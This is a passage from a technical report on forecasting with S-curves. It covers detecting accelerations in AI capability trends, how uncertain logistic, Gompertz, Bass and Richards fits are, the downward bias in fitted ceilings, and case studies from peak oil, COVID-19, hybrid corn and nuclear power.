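Ho and colleagues generated simulated models whose capabilities rose in a straight line until a chosen date and then rose two, four or eight times as fast. A typical setup had 600 models spread over ten years and 30 benchmarks of rising difficulty. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the simulation discarded scores near 0% or 100%. The detection program used only the remaining scores to reconstruct the models' capabilities. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a date it selected, and reported an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first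 by more than a set ratio.

When all models accelerated and noise was moderate, the program detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, roughly half the time horizon's doubling time. Noise affected detection time most, as in the worked example. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

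However, in simulations with no acceleration, the program still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. An alarm is therefore weak evidence. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has accelerated, an alarm would raise that probability only to about 23%, even if the program never missed a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations that other evidence should then confirm, and suggest that established methods for sequential testing might do better.

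Their result on real data depended on the choice of threshold. The best fit put a break in the spring of 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. The program did not count this as an acceleration because the increase was by a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2.

The delay of two to three months doesn't apply to saturation, because the slope in the simulations doubled abruptly. On a logistic curve, the slope of ln y takes about one initial doubling time to fall from 95% to 90% of its starting value. An equivalent rule for slowdowns, which waited for the slope to halve, would not detect saturation until the curve reached its midpoint. Detecting it earlier requires a test that responds to a small, steadily growing bend, and such a test needs a longer record.

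### How much of the curve reveals the ceiling?

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Alain Debecker and Modis, 1994) is the most extensive attempt to answer this question. Debecker and Modis generated data from logistic curves, added random noise and fitted about 35,000 curves to the results, varying the size of the errors and the part of the curve that the data covered. Each fit minimised chi-square, the sum of squared differences between data and curve, with each difference first divided by its expected error. They compiled the results into tables that give the uncertainty in the ceiling, the growth rate and the date of the midpoint for a given error per reading, fraction of the curve seen so far and confidence level.

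Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each reading is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling will be within 20% of the estimate with 90% confidence. A later essay, *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), gives the confidence level as 95% and the number of fits as 40,000. The earlier figures are more cautious and come from the study's own summary.

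A forecaster who meets the conditions of the rule knows roughly where the ceiling is, but still can't tell whether growth has peaked, because the estimated ceiling could be off by 20%. If a series seems to have reached half its ceiling, and the true ceiling could be 20% higher or lower, then the series has reached between 42% and 62.5% of it. The midpoint could be half an initial doubling time in the future or three-quarters of one in the past.

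Precision improves quickly later in the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) applied the look-up tables to US crude oil from traditional extraction, using data that covered 85% of the fitted curve. At 95% confidence, the uncertainty was 2.8% in the ceiling and three months in the date of the midpoint, June 1976. The ceiling is the estimated total that traditional extraction will ever yield, so it sets no limit on US oil production by newer methods.

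The tables measure only the effect of noise, because all the artificial data came from logistic curves. The errors in the parameters are also correlated. Debecker and Modis (2021) recall in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* that the ceiling and the slope were negatively correlated in their simulations, the same trade-off as in the simulated coral reef.

In his contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, Modis attributes to Marinakis and Walsh the view that no estimate of the ceiling can be trusted before the midpoint. He cites his own simulations with Debecker as the way to quantify the uncertainty instead. Marinakis had been more optimistic in *Forecasting technology diffusion with the Richards model* (2012), which used a generalised logistic curve with an extra shape parameter. He generated points from the model and tried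 to recover its parameters from only some of them. Closely spaced points were enough if they ran to the "first inflection point", while widely spaced ones had to reach the third. These terms presumably refer to the points of greatest acceleration and greatest deceleration, at about 21% and 79% of the ceiling on an ordinary logistic curve.

The two positions are compatible, because points computed from a model have no noise and real readings do. Wagenvoort found in *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), an Oxford thesis on energy technologies, that estimates of the ceiling still varied widely when the data covered 30% of the curve. The midpoint is not a mathematical threshold for reliable estimates, though, because reliability also depends on how noisy the data are. A forecaster whose measurements have 1% errors could reasonably trust an estimate made before the midpoint, while one whose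 measurements have 20% errors should distrust even an estimate made well after it.

Information from outside the series can also make earlier forecasts possible. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) used the growth curves of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, to build and test a forecasting method. Its point forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even when they were made decades ahead and started from 5% of the eventual level. The forecasts drew on regularities across technologies as well as on the first 5% of each curve, so they do not refute Marinakis and Walsh. A factor of two is also a wide margin for a share. If the forecast is that 40% of firms will eventually use a technology, the range is 20% to 80%.

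### The one-third rule

In *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, Tátrai and Várallyay (2020) derived a more permissive rule from the first months of COVID-19 by testing when a logistic curve fitted to cumulative cases starts to predict the final total. For Chinese regions where the outbreak seemed to be over, they fitted a curve to the first 10 days of data, then to the first 11, and so on, and compared each predicted total with the actual one. Early predictions were usually 10 to 50 times too high, then converged within about 10 to 20 days.

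They judged the reliability of predictions during an outbreak by R, the predicted final total divided by the latest count. They considered predictions reliable once R fell below 3, meaning the outbreak had passed one third of its predicted total. When R was far above 3, predictions were often 5 to 30 times the actual total. After the early phase of huge overestimates, predictions with R between 2 and 3 were at most twice the actual total. At R = 2, they were still 1.3 to 1.7 times the actual total.

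A true logistic curve reaches one third of its ceiling exactly one initial doubling time before its midpoint, so the rule would give a useful warning. But R depends on the predicted total, which is the number being tested. If noise or a temporary slowdown makes the fitted ceiling too low, R will also be low, and the bad prediction will pass. The rule can therefore catch predictions that are far too high, but it does little to catch those that are far too low.

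In the same paper, Tátrai and Várallyay used data up to 27 March 2020 to predict final totals of 272,177 cases for the United States (R = 2.68) and 5,288 for Brazil (R = 1.55). By their rule, both predictions were reliable, and Brazil's was among the safer ones because its R was below 2. Both countries passed those totals within about a week and had counted millions of cases by the end of the year.

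This is partly because the rule was based only on regions whose outbreaks had already ended, so predictions there could be checked only against a single completed wave. Tátrai and Várallyay excluded places where the trend had broken, such as South Korea, or where a second wave had begun, such as Guangdong. They also assumed that testing and social behaviour would stay the same.

Their curve also differs from the ordinary logistic. The total is proportional to (t/t_c)^p/(1 + (t/t_c)^p), where t_c is the date of the halfway point and p sets the steepness. Early on, the total grows as a power of time, so its relative growth rate, about p/t, falls from the start even when the ceiling is far away. The total therefore doesn't reach one third of its ceiling a fixed number of doubling times before the halfway point, and a limit of R = 3 tuned to this curve has no particular meaning for another curve.

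A forecaster can avoid some of the circularity by checking whether the fitted ceiling remains stable as new readings arrive. If the ceiling keeps rising roughly in step with the latest reading, R can stay below 3 for a long time while every prediction fails.

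## Which curve should be fitted, and which way do the fits err?

Early data rarely show which S-shaped curve a series follows, but the choice of curve can change the estimated ceiling severalfold. Fitted ceilings tend to be too low because noise and common fitting methods bias them towards the latest reading. They can also be far too high, especially when growth stays close to exponential for a long time and then slows abruptly.

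### The Gompertz, Bass and Richards curves

On a logistic curve, the relative growth rate falls in a straight line as the level rises. On a Gompertz curve, which Benjamin Gompertz first proposed as a model of mortality, it falls in a straight line as the logarithm of the level rises:

y' = cy ln(L/y)

Relative growth on a Gompertz curve is very fast at the start and slows early. The inflection point comes at about 37% of the ceiling L (L/e), and the curve then approaches the ceiling slowly. The same curve results if relative growth decays at a constant rate c, however many potential adopters are left, so a good Gompertz fit doesn't prove that a market is running out of customers.

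The Bass curve, the usual choice in marketing, describes first purchases of a new product:

y' = (p + qy/L)(L − y)

Here L − y is the number of potential adopters who have not yet adopted. In each period, each of them has a chance p of adopting independently, for example because of advertising, and a further chance qy/L of adopting by imitation, which grows with the share who already have the product. If p is zero, the curve is logistic. Otherwise growth starts at about pL adopters per period, and the inflection point comes at a fraction (1 − p/q)/2 of the ceiling, which is just under half when q is much larger than p. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) fitted both curves to home solar installations and found p indistinguishable from zero, so the two curves described the data equally well.

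A good Bass fit doesn't prove that people imitate each other either. *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models* (Peres, Muller and Mahajan, 2010) describes a rival explanation, that people differ in what they can afford. If the price falls and incomes have a skewed, log-normal distribution, adoption follows an S-shaped curve even if nobody influences anybody else.

The Richards curve adds a shape parameter, a, to the logistic:

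y' = ky(1 − (y/L)^a)

The curve is logistic when a = 1 and becomes the Gompertz as a approaches zero (with ka held constant). Larger values of a delay the slowdown. For example, when a = 2, the inflection point comes at 58% of the ceiling.

### One set of readings, several ceilings

Suppose a forecaster knows exactly the current level y, the relative growth rate r, and the proportional rate δ at which r is falling. Let x = r/δ. Solving each growth equation for the ceiling gives y(1 + x) for the logistic curve, y·eˣ for the Gompertz and y(1 + ax)^(1/a) for the Richards. The table shows these ceilings as multiples of the current level.

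| x = r/δ | Richards, a = 2 | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 (inflection point) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 148 |

A quantity growing at 60% a year, with that rate itself falling by 20% a year, has x = 60/20 = 3. It will level off at four times its present size if the curve is logistic and at about twenty times if it is a Gompertz. Absolute growth always peaks when x = 1, so the test for whether the peak has passed is the same for all three curves. Their estimates of the ceiling differ until well after the peak.

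If r has not begun to fall, x is infinite and no curve in the table gives a ceiling. *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about* (2019) reports this problem in national data on solar panels. In most of the countries studied, growth had returned to its early rate or exceeded it, which made it impossible to estimate the market's eventual size directly.

The estimates can differ widely with real data, as they did for a 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a relative of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (*Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections of Bundibugyo Virus*, 2026) fitted several curves to 21 counts of confirmed cases, which rose from 8 in mid-May to 2,073 in mid-July.

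| Curve | Typical error (root mean square) | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 56 cases | 2,435 |
| Gompertz | 34 cases | 3,512 |
| Richards, shape unrestricted | 19 cases | over 24,000 |

The unrestricted Richards fit had a negative shape parameter, which makes the slowdown even more gradual than on a Gompertz curve. Mwenebitu and colleagues concluded that the final size of the outbreak could not be identified from the data. The usual margins of error did not reflect this uncertainty. For January 2027, the 95% range was 2,182 to 2,722 cases with the logistic curve and 3,049 to 4,110 with the Gompertz, so the two ranges did not overlap.

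### Why a good fit doesn't identify the curve

Researchers have compared growth curves for decades without finding a single best one. Young's *Technological growth curves* (1993) compared forecasting models to help forecasters match the curve to the data. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 models and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point occurs. They simulated data from known curves and checked whether goodness of fit and the stability of the estimates could identify the right model. These criteria identified the right class more reliably than the best model within it. Sandberg and colleagues quote Meade and Islam's warning that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification".

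Siriram (2022), in *Forecasting new product growth*, tested seven curves on ten more recent products, including iPhones, Facebook, Netflix, bitcoin and industrial robots, and also found that no curve was dominant.

Flexible curves such as the Richards, which can take the shape of either a logistic or a Gompertz, have extra parameters that also fit noise. In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Meade and Islam fitted 17 models to 20 years of telephone ownership data, in 25 series from 15 countries, and forecast the next 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, the local logistic and the Gompertz all forecast clearly better than more elaborate models such as the extended logistic. In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), they concluded that simpler models tend to forecast better and that short-term forecasts are a good indicator of whether a model is appropriate.

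A forecaster can therefore hold back the last few readings and compare how well each curve predicts them. This tests each curve's forecasts rather than its fit to past data, but a curve that predicts the next year well can still have the wrong ceiling. In Meade and Islam's simulations, averaging the forecasts of several models also tended to beat the individual forecasts. Averaging reduces the error from choosing a bad model, but if every model predicts a slowdown too early, the average will too.

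Sometimes a model of individual decisions predicts adoption better than a fitted growth curve. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass curve to early data on home solar power. The curve's predictions of later adoption were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of how individual households decide whether to buy. The paper attributes the Bass curve's poor result to the early stage of adoption, when the data had not yet formed an S-shaped curve.

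### Errors in levels and errors in logarithms

Least squares chooses the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors, so the choice depends on how the forecaster measures those errors. If the forecaster uses raw numbers (levels), an error of 10 cases counts the same whether the true number is 20 or 20,000, whereas using logarithms makes a 10% error count the same whatever the true number is.

Fits in levels therefore depend mainly on the latest and largest readings. In the logistic series tabulated at the start of the report, which rises from 1% to 39% in six years, a 3% error in the last reading adds about 1,500 times as much to the sum of squares as a 3% error in the first. A curve can miss the early growth completely and still have the smallest sum of squares. Mwenebitu and colleagues fitted their curves in levels. There were 8 confirmed cases on the first day, but the parameters they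 report give about 98 for the logistic curve, 51 for the Gompertz and 218 for the exponential.

Fits in logarithms have the opposite weakness, because an error by a factor of two in the latest week counts no more than the same error in the first week. *Short-term forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak in India* used log-transformed case counts up to 20 December 2020 to forecast the total for 4 January 2021. The logistic curve gave 5.09 million, with a 95% interval from 5.06 to 5.11 million, and the Gompertz curve gave 6.58 million. Both forecasts were far below the 10 million cases India had already passed on 19 December, although the two curves explained 97% and 99% of the variance.

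Fitting in logarithms rather than levels also affects which type of curve fits best. Logarithms give weight to the period when relative growth was highest, so they favour a Gompertz curve over a logistic if growth slowed steadily from the outset. *A New Method to Determine the Presence of Continuous Variation in Parameters* (2021) gives the example of LCD televisions, whose cumulative sales from 2003 to 2007 looked exponential on an ordinary chart even though their relative growth rate had been decaying throughout, as it does on a Gompertz curve.

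The right scale depends on how the measurement errors behave. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) assumed that errors were proportional to the number of cars and therefore fitted the logarithms. For a survey of firms, neither scale is quite right. If the true share rises from 1% to 25% and the sample size stays the same, the standard error grows about fourfold in percentage points but falls by more than four-fifths relative to the share. Dividing each difference by its own expected error, as Debecker and Modis did in their simulations, accounts for both changes.

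### Why fitted ceilings tend to be too low

When a Bass curve is fitted, the estimated ceiling often lies close to the latest number of adopters. As more data arrive, the estimated ceiling rises and the imitation coefficient, q, falls. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) refitted the curve to 12 innovations, adding later observations step by step. On average, a 10% increase in the number of adopters went with a 5% increase in the estimated ceiling, a 10% decrease in q and a 15% increase in the innovation coefficient, p. At that rate, a doubling of adopters would raise the estimated ceiling by about 40%.

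A growing population or a change in advertising can cause such a drift in real markets. Van den Bulte and Lilien therefore also simulated data from a Bass curve with fixed parameters, and the estimates drifted by about as much. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling was as much as 20% too low and the estimated q as much as 30% too high. The bias depended on how noisy the data were, how few readings there were and how far the last reading was below the true ceiling.

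They traced the problem to ill-conditioning, meaning the data contain too little information for the number of parameters, so a low ceiling with strong imitation fits about as well as a high ceiling with weak imitation. Making the model more flexible did not help. In six of the innovations, adding parameters to capture what the Bass curve might have left out made the drift larger.

Unbiased noise can produce ceiling estimates that are mostly too low. In the earlier three-value example, the true ceiling is 100. If the middle value has a random error with a standard deviation of 3%, the calculation gives no ceiling in 38% of cases, which a forecaster would probably discard as failed fits. The median of the remaining estimates is about 41.

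Modis reports the same tendency from 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits. He writes that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure's constraints allow, whatever the program, and that noisier data make this worse. His remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest reasonable ceiling, which usually comes from giving recent readings the most weight. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. The remedy moves the estimate in the right direction if the bias is downward, but it doesn't determine how large the correction should be.

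The estimated ceiling can also drift down as data accumulate. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, simulated adoption with a more flexible curve that includes the Bass curve as a special case and lets people differ in their propensity to buy. They then fitted the Bass curve to these data and to 12 real series. When the true curve had more left skew than a Bass curve, the estimated ceiling rose as data accumulated, as Van den Bulte and Lilien had found, but it fell when the true curve had more right skew. "Right skew" here describes departures from the Bass curve within this one family, so it doesn't determine the direction of the error for other curves. A Gompertz curve also has a long right tail, but a logistic curve matched to its early part gives a ceiling that is too low, as the first table of ceilings implies.

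Bemmaor and Lee also fitted their simulated data with the flexible curve that had generated it, and the ceiling still drifted upwards, in some cases much more than with the Bass curve. On the real series, the flexible curve forecast better than the Bass curve one period ahead, but its accuracy deteriorated faster at two and three periods.

### Peak oil

In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970, which it did. He combined an industry estimate of how much oil could be recovered with a hand-drawn production curve. In later studies he modeled cumulative production with a logistic curve, so annual production peaks at the curve's inflection point. Many forecasters have since applied the same idea to other regions and to the world.

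Hubbert's success owed little to curve fitting. *Hubbert's model*, a 2005 Oil & Gas Journal article by the energy consultant Alfred Cavallo, refitted the US production data for 1911 to 1961 that Hubbert used in a later study. Curves with ceilings from 150 to 600 billion barrels explained 99.5% to 99.9% of the variance. The best fit had the lowest ceiling and put the peak in 1964, three years after the data ended. Hubbert chose 170 billion barrels, in line with most geological estimates of the time.

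Cavallo also calculated that a ceiling of 350 billion barrels, about twice Hubbert's, would have delayed the peak only until 1982. A large error in the ceiling led to a much smaller error in the date because production was growing fast enough to use up the extra oil quickly.

Forecasts of world oil production went wrong even with far more data. *A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* fitted a logistic curve to world production up to 2016. The curve followed the cumulative data closely and gave a ceiling of 1,922 billion barrels, with annual production peaking in 2001. But 1,423 billion barrels had already been extracted, and reported proven reserves were another 1,707 billion, which together make more than 3,100 billion. The curve also implied production of about 24 billion barrels in 2016, when actual production was 35 billion and still rising. This gap is hard to see on a chart of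 cumulative extraction, because each year adds little to the total.

Other forecasters had arrived at similar ceilings. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Petroleum resources pessimism debunked in Hubbert model and Hubbert modelers' assessment*, most estimates were near 2 trillion barrels, about twice production to date. On a logistic curve, a ceiling at twice the current total means production is peaking now. In *Hubbert's legacy*, Sorrell and Speirs (2010) reviewed the curve-fitting methods behind such estimates and concluded that the methods apply less widely than their supporters claim and have wider margins of error than usual practice assumes.

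Even the successful US forecast eventually failed. Hydraulic fracturing made oil in shale economical to extract, and production rose steeply after 2008. The US Energy Information Administration's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) gives a record of 13.7 million barrels a day for 2025, compared with about 9.4 million at the peak in the early 1970s.

### COVID-19 in 2020

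Epidemic forecasts in 2020 showed the same pattern within weeks instead of decades. Sandberg and colleagues cite a July 2020 paper that predicted a total of 14.12 million infections worldwide. Confirmed cases passed that number the same month, and by September 2021 they were at least ten times the prediction.

They also reproduced the error in a simulated outbreak, where the true inflection point was known. Each day they fitted a logistic curve to the cases so far, and the estimated inflection point kept moving forward with the date of the forecast. It settled only when the outbreak reached its actual inflection point, around day 20. On almost any day before then, a forecaster would have announced that the peak was close.

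The Bundibugyo forecasts described above were also too low. Mwenebitu and colleagues refitted the Gompertz curve to data ending at four earlier dates, and the resulting forecasts underestimated the mid-July total by between 27% for the earliest and 5.6% for the latest. Fitted to all the data, the logistic and Gompertz curves both placed the inflection point around day 42 or 43. But the reports show about 39 new cases a day at that time and about 47 a day in the final week, so daily new cases had not clearly peaked.

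At least one of the COVID-19 forecasts erred in both directions, too high for the first wave and far too low for the epidemic as a whole. *Prediction of the final size for COVID-19 epidemic using machine learning* used Egyptian data up to 15 June 2020 to predict a peak on 22 June and an end on 8 September at about 167,000 cases. Egypt's first wave did peak in June, but the count on 8 September was only about 100,000. Later waves took it past 500,000.

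Martinez, Aragon and Nunes (2020), in *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic*, fitted Richards curves to case data from the Brazilian states of São Paulo and Ceará on successive dates. The curves matched the existing data well throughout, but forecasts for the same state moved in both directions. Reported cases dipped near the end of May, probably because of delays in diagnosis or reporting, and the fits made the peak look imminent. Reports then surged in Ceará, and the forecast made on 10 June was more pessimistic than the one made on 29 June.

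### Is an early ceiling a lower bound?

Because early estimates are often too low, Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound. They note that such estimates tend towards twice the current level, and give a reason why this is a natural guess. If a forecaster knows that the ceiling is above the current level y but has no idea of its scale, a standard assumption gives a probability of y/z that the ceiling exceeds any higher level z. The ceiling is then equally likely to be above or below 2y.

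Whether the advice works depends on how relative growth falls as the level rises. A logistic fit assumes that it falls in a straight line and puts the ceiling at the level where the line reaches zero. If relative growth actually falls steeply at first and then more gently, the estimated ceiling is too low and is indeed a lower bound. If it falls gently at first and then steeply, the estimate is too high. The table shows the ceiling a forecaster would get by matching a logistic curve to noise-free values of the level, the growth rate and its slowdown at one moment.

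| Level reached, as a share of the true ceiling | Estimate if the true curve is a Gompertz | Estimate if the true curve is a Richards with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% of the true ceiling | 10 times the true ceiling |
| 10% | 33% | 5 times |
| 20% | 52% | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 85% | 1.25 times |

Sandberg and colleagues give nearly the opposite condition. They say the lower bound is reasonable if damping grows linearly or faster with the level, and the estimate is an upper bound if damping grows quickly from the start. They may be arguing about the guess of 2y, which is too low for any curve that hasn't yet reached half its ceiling. Their condition doesn't hold for a logistic curve fitted to accurate data, where early damping makes the estimate too low and late damping makes it too high.

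The advice also works, in a sense, for growth that has no ceiling. *Emergence of Scaling in Complex Substitutive Systems* (2017) found that early growth in its data followed a power of time instead of an exponential. If a quantity grows with the square of time, a logistic curve matched to it at any moment has a ceiling three times the current level. The estimated ceiling rises with the quantity and is always too low.

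Noise weakens the guarantee even when the curve is logistic. In the three-value example, a random error is as likely to raise or remove the estimated ceiling as to lower it. The downward bias that Van den Bulte and Lilien measured is an average over many fits, so any single estimate can still be too high. A forecaster who treats every early ceiling as a minimum could be badly wrong, as Tátrai and Várallyay's huge early overestimates for Chinese regions show.

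Plotting relative growth against the level is a partial check. If the points fall steeply and then flatten out, the ceiling of a logistic fit is probably too low, and if they stay flat and then drop, it is probably too high. The plot covers only the levels the series has already passed, so it can't rule out a sharper drop later.

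## What do past technologies show about adoption curves?

The share of people or firms using a new technology has usually followed an S-shaped curve, but the early part of the curve has rarely shown where it would level off. Some ceilings that looked final later rose, and measures of how much people use a technology often have no fixed ceiling. For example, researchers reported in 2017 that the growth of solar power was slowing. They were right, but the world now has at least six times as much solar capacity as the ceiling they estimated.

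### Hybrid corn

The classic study of an adoption curve is *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957). Hybrid corn comes from crossing inbred lines, and it yielded about 20% more than the ordinary varieties that American farmers grew before. Its share of Iowa's corn acreage rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the same kind of record in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. This reduced the differences between places to three numbers: the date when hybrids reached 10% of their ceiling, the speed of adoption after that, and the ceiling.

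Griliches set the ceilings by eye. He plotted each series on logistic graph paper, which has a log-odds scale, and tried different ceilings until the points lay close to a straight line. He then dropped all readings below 5% or above 95% of the chosen ceiling, because their percentage errors could be very large, and estimated the other two numbers from the rest. The table shows his results for four states, with the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling calculated from his estimates of speed.

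| State | Year hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling, as a share of corn acreage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Tennessee | 1943 | 12.9 | 80% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 8.8 | 80% |

Southern ceilings were low because hybrids brought smaller average gains there. A large average gain gives every farmer a reason to switch, but when the gain is small, some farmers would lose money. Many farmers in marginal corn areas also grew only a little corn for their families and animals and had no use for a bigger harvest. Together, corn acreage per farm and pre-hybrid yields explained 71% of the variation in the states' ceilings, measured on a log-odds scale.

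This suggests that a forecaster could estimate a ceiling early by working out who would gain from the technology. But the estimate holds only while those gains stay the same. In Louisiana, the fitted curve explained 99% of the variance in the transformed data and passed 90% of its ceiling around 1955, so adoption seemed almost complete with hybrid corn on about half of the acreage. Today nearly all corn grown in the United States is hybrid.

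Griliches warned that adoption ceilings could shift if corn became more profitable or if markets and storage improved. He saw some signs of this in the South but doubted that they mattered much for his results. He later described time in his logistic curve as "essentially exogenous". The curve depends only on the date, so better seed or higher prices cannot raise its ceiling. Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, used more recent data and better estimating techniques to reassess how far profitability explained the different speeds of adoption.

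Early figures from Iowa would also have been a poor guide to when the South would start planting hybrid corn. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each growing area, and southern farmers had no satisfactory ones until the mid-1940s, so a forecaster in 1940 would have been wrong to blame slow southern adoption on cautious farmers. Griliches therefore studied when hybrids became available separately from how quickly farmers accepted them.

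Adding together places that start adopting at different times also produces a flatter curve. Six of the nine Illinois districts that Griliches lists had growth coefficients between 0.98 and 1.18, but the coefficient for the whole state was only 0.79. The combined curve is usually not logistic, even if each district's curve is.

### Substitution with an assumed ceiling

In the 1960s the economist Edwin Mansfield studied how quickly firms copied innovations from other firms in their industry. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, place his work among the epidemic models, in which potential adopters hold back because they lack information, which they can get only from existing users. Adoption then follows a logistic curve, as it does in the Bass model when everyone imitates.

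John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric gave forecasters a simpler version in 1971. They treated technological change as a new product taking over the market of an old one, and wrote the new product's share, f, as

f' = 2αf(1 − f)

Here α sets the speed. This is the logistic equation with the ceiling fixed at 100%, so a forecaster can plot the share on a log-odds scale and extend the straight line. A known ceiling makes forecasting much easier, as the three-value example showed. But Fisher and Pry's method sets the ceiling by assuming that the new product will completely replace the old one. In 1955, that assumption would have predicted the adoption of hybrid corn in Louisiana better than the curve that fitted the data, but it would have failed badly for nuclear power as a replacement for coal.

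### When the data include intensity of use

Most studies that found good logistic fits counted adopters but didn't measure how much each one used the technology, an omission that also complicates surveys of AI. In *Five Facts You Need to Know about Technology Diffusion*, Diego Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito found that the logistic curve often doesn't fit when the data include intensity of use.

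Their database covers about two centuries and more than 150 countries. It measures use relative to population or the size of the economy, for example as electricity produced or card payments per person. Card payments per person equal the share of people who have a card, which can't exceed 100%, multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder, which has no fixed ceiling.

Comin and Mestieri report that Comin, Hobijn and Rovito tried to fit a separate logistic curve to each of 5,678 technology-country pairs, covering 115 technologies. In 1,291 cases they could not fit one, because the data covered only the late stages and had too little curvature. Another 466 cases involved obsolete technologies in decline, such as sailing ships. The logistic curve failed in 53% of the remaining 3,921 pairs.

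| Why the logistic curve failed | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| The ceiling kept rising | 1,098 |
| The fitted speed was negative, although the technology was not obsolete | 454 |
| The fitted start was implausibly late | 336 |
| The fitted start came before the technology's invention | 202 |

More than half of the failures came from rising ceilings, in technologies such as cars, trucks, televisions, personal computers, cash machines and rail freight. The true failure rate may be higher than 53%, since these criteria catch only curves with implausible parameters, and a fit that passed could still have given a poor forecast.

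Comin and Mestieri propose a different curve for such data. On a logarithmic scale, use rises steeply after the technology reaches a country, then bends into a straight line. In the long run, use keeps growing at a slower, roughly constant percentage rate, so the early slowdown does not indicate a ceiling. In this model, countries differ only in how late the technology arrives and how intensively they use it. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve during the bend would predict a ceiling that use would eventually pass.

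Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found that the late arrival of technologies accounted for a significant part of the divergence in incomes between countries in the nineteenth century, while differences in how intensively countries used them accounted for the divergence in the twentieth. A record of who had adopted each technology would have missed most of these differences in use.

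### How long wide adoption takes

Estimates of how long technologies take to spread range from a few years to a century, partly because they measure different things. *Technology Diffusion Study by Diego A. Comin and Bart Hobijn* (2008) reports that the average country takes 47 years to adopt a typical technology, though this varies widely across countries and technologies. The supplement to *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, by Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, reports that 15 technologies, most of them for generating electricity, took between 12 and 98 years to spread from country to country.

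Comin and Mestieri also describe a measure of how many years one country's use of a technology lags behind another's. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Spain's lag in personal computers was 13 years in 2002.

| What the estimate measures | Time |
|---|---|
| Hybrid corn in Iowa, from 10% to 90% of its ceiling | 4 years |
| Hybrid corn in Tennessee, from 10% to 90% of its ceiling | 13 years |
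| Spain's lag behind the United States in personal computers per person, 2002 | 13 years |
| Uruguay's lag behind the United States in electricity per person, 1990 | 41 years |
| Average time for a country to adopt a typical technology | 47 years |
| Spread of 15 technologies between countries | 12 to 98 years |

Comin and Mestieri cite a study by Cox and Alm, which found that the time for a new consumer technology to reach a quarter of its potential users in the United States fell over the twentieth century. This is evidence about how fast adoption happens, not about where it stops. Farmers in Tennessee adopted hybrid corn at a third of the speed of farmers in Iowa, but hybrids still ended up being almost all the corn they planted.

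### Nuclear power

Nuclear power grew exponentially for a decade and then almost stopped growing, far below the level its growth rate implied. *Limits to growth in the renewable energy sector* (Hansen, Narbel and Aksnes, 2017) lists the world's installed capacity in gigawatts (GW) at five-year intervals. The table shows the ceiling a forecaster would have calculated in 1980, 1985 and 1990 by applying the three-value formula from earlier to the three latest readings at each date.

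| Readings | Capacity | Ceiling of the logistic curve through them |
|---|---|---|
| 1970, 1975, 1980 | 16, 72 and 133 GW | 152 GW |
| 1975, 1980, 1985 | 72, 133 and 246 GW | none |
| 1980, 1985, 1990 | 133, 246 and 318 GW | 356 GW |

In 1980 the calculation would have shown an almost fully grown industry, but capacity nearly doubled in the next five years. In 1985 the three latest readings lay almost exactly on an exponential curve growing 13% a year. Extending that curve to 2000 gives about 1,550 GW, but actual capacity that year was 350 GW. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) similarly notes that a 1980 forecast of nuclear power production based only on past production would have been far more optimistic than a later one.

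The stall had begun by 1985. Hansen and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the whole record and got a midpoint in 1982 or 1983 and a ceiling between 364 and 376 GW. Reactors take years to build, so those that came online in the early 1980s reflected decisions from the 1970s. A forecaster would have seen the stall earlier in orders for new reactors than in capacity.

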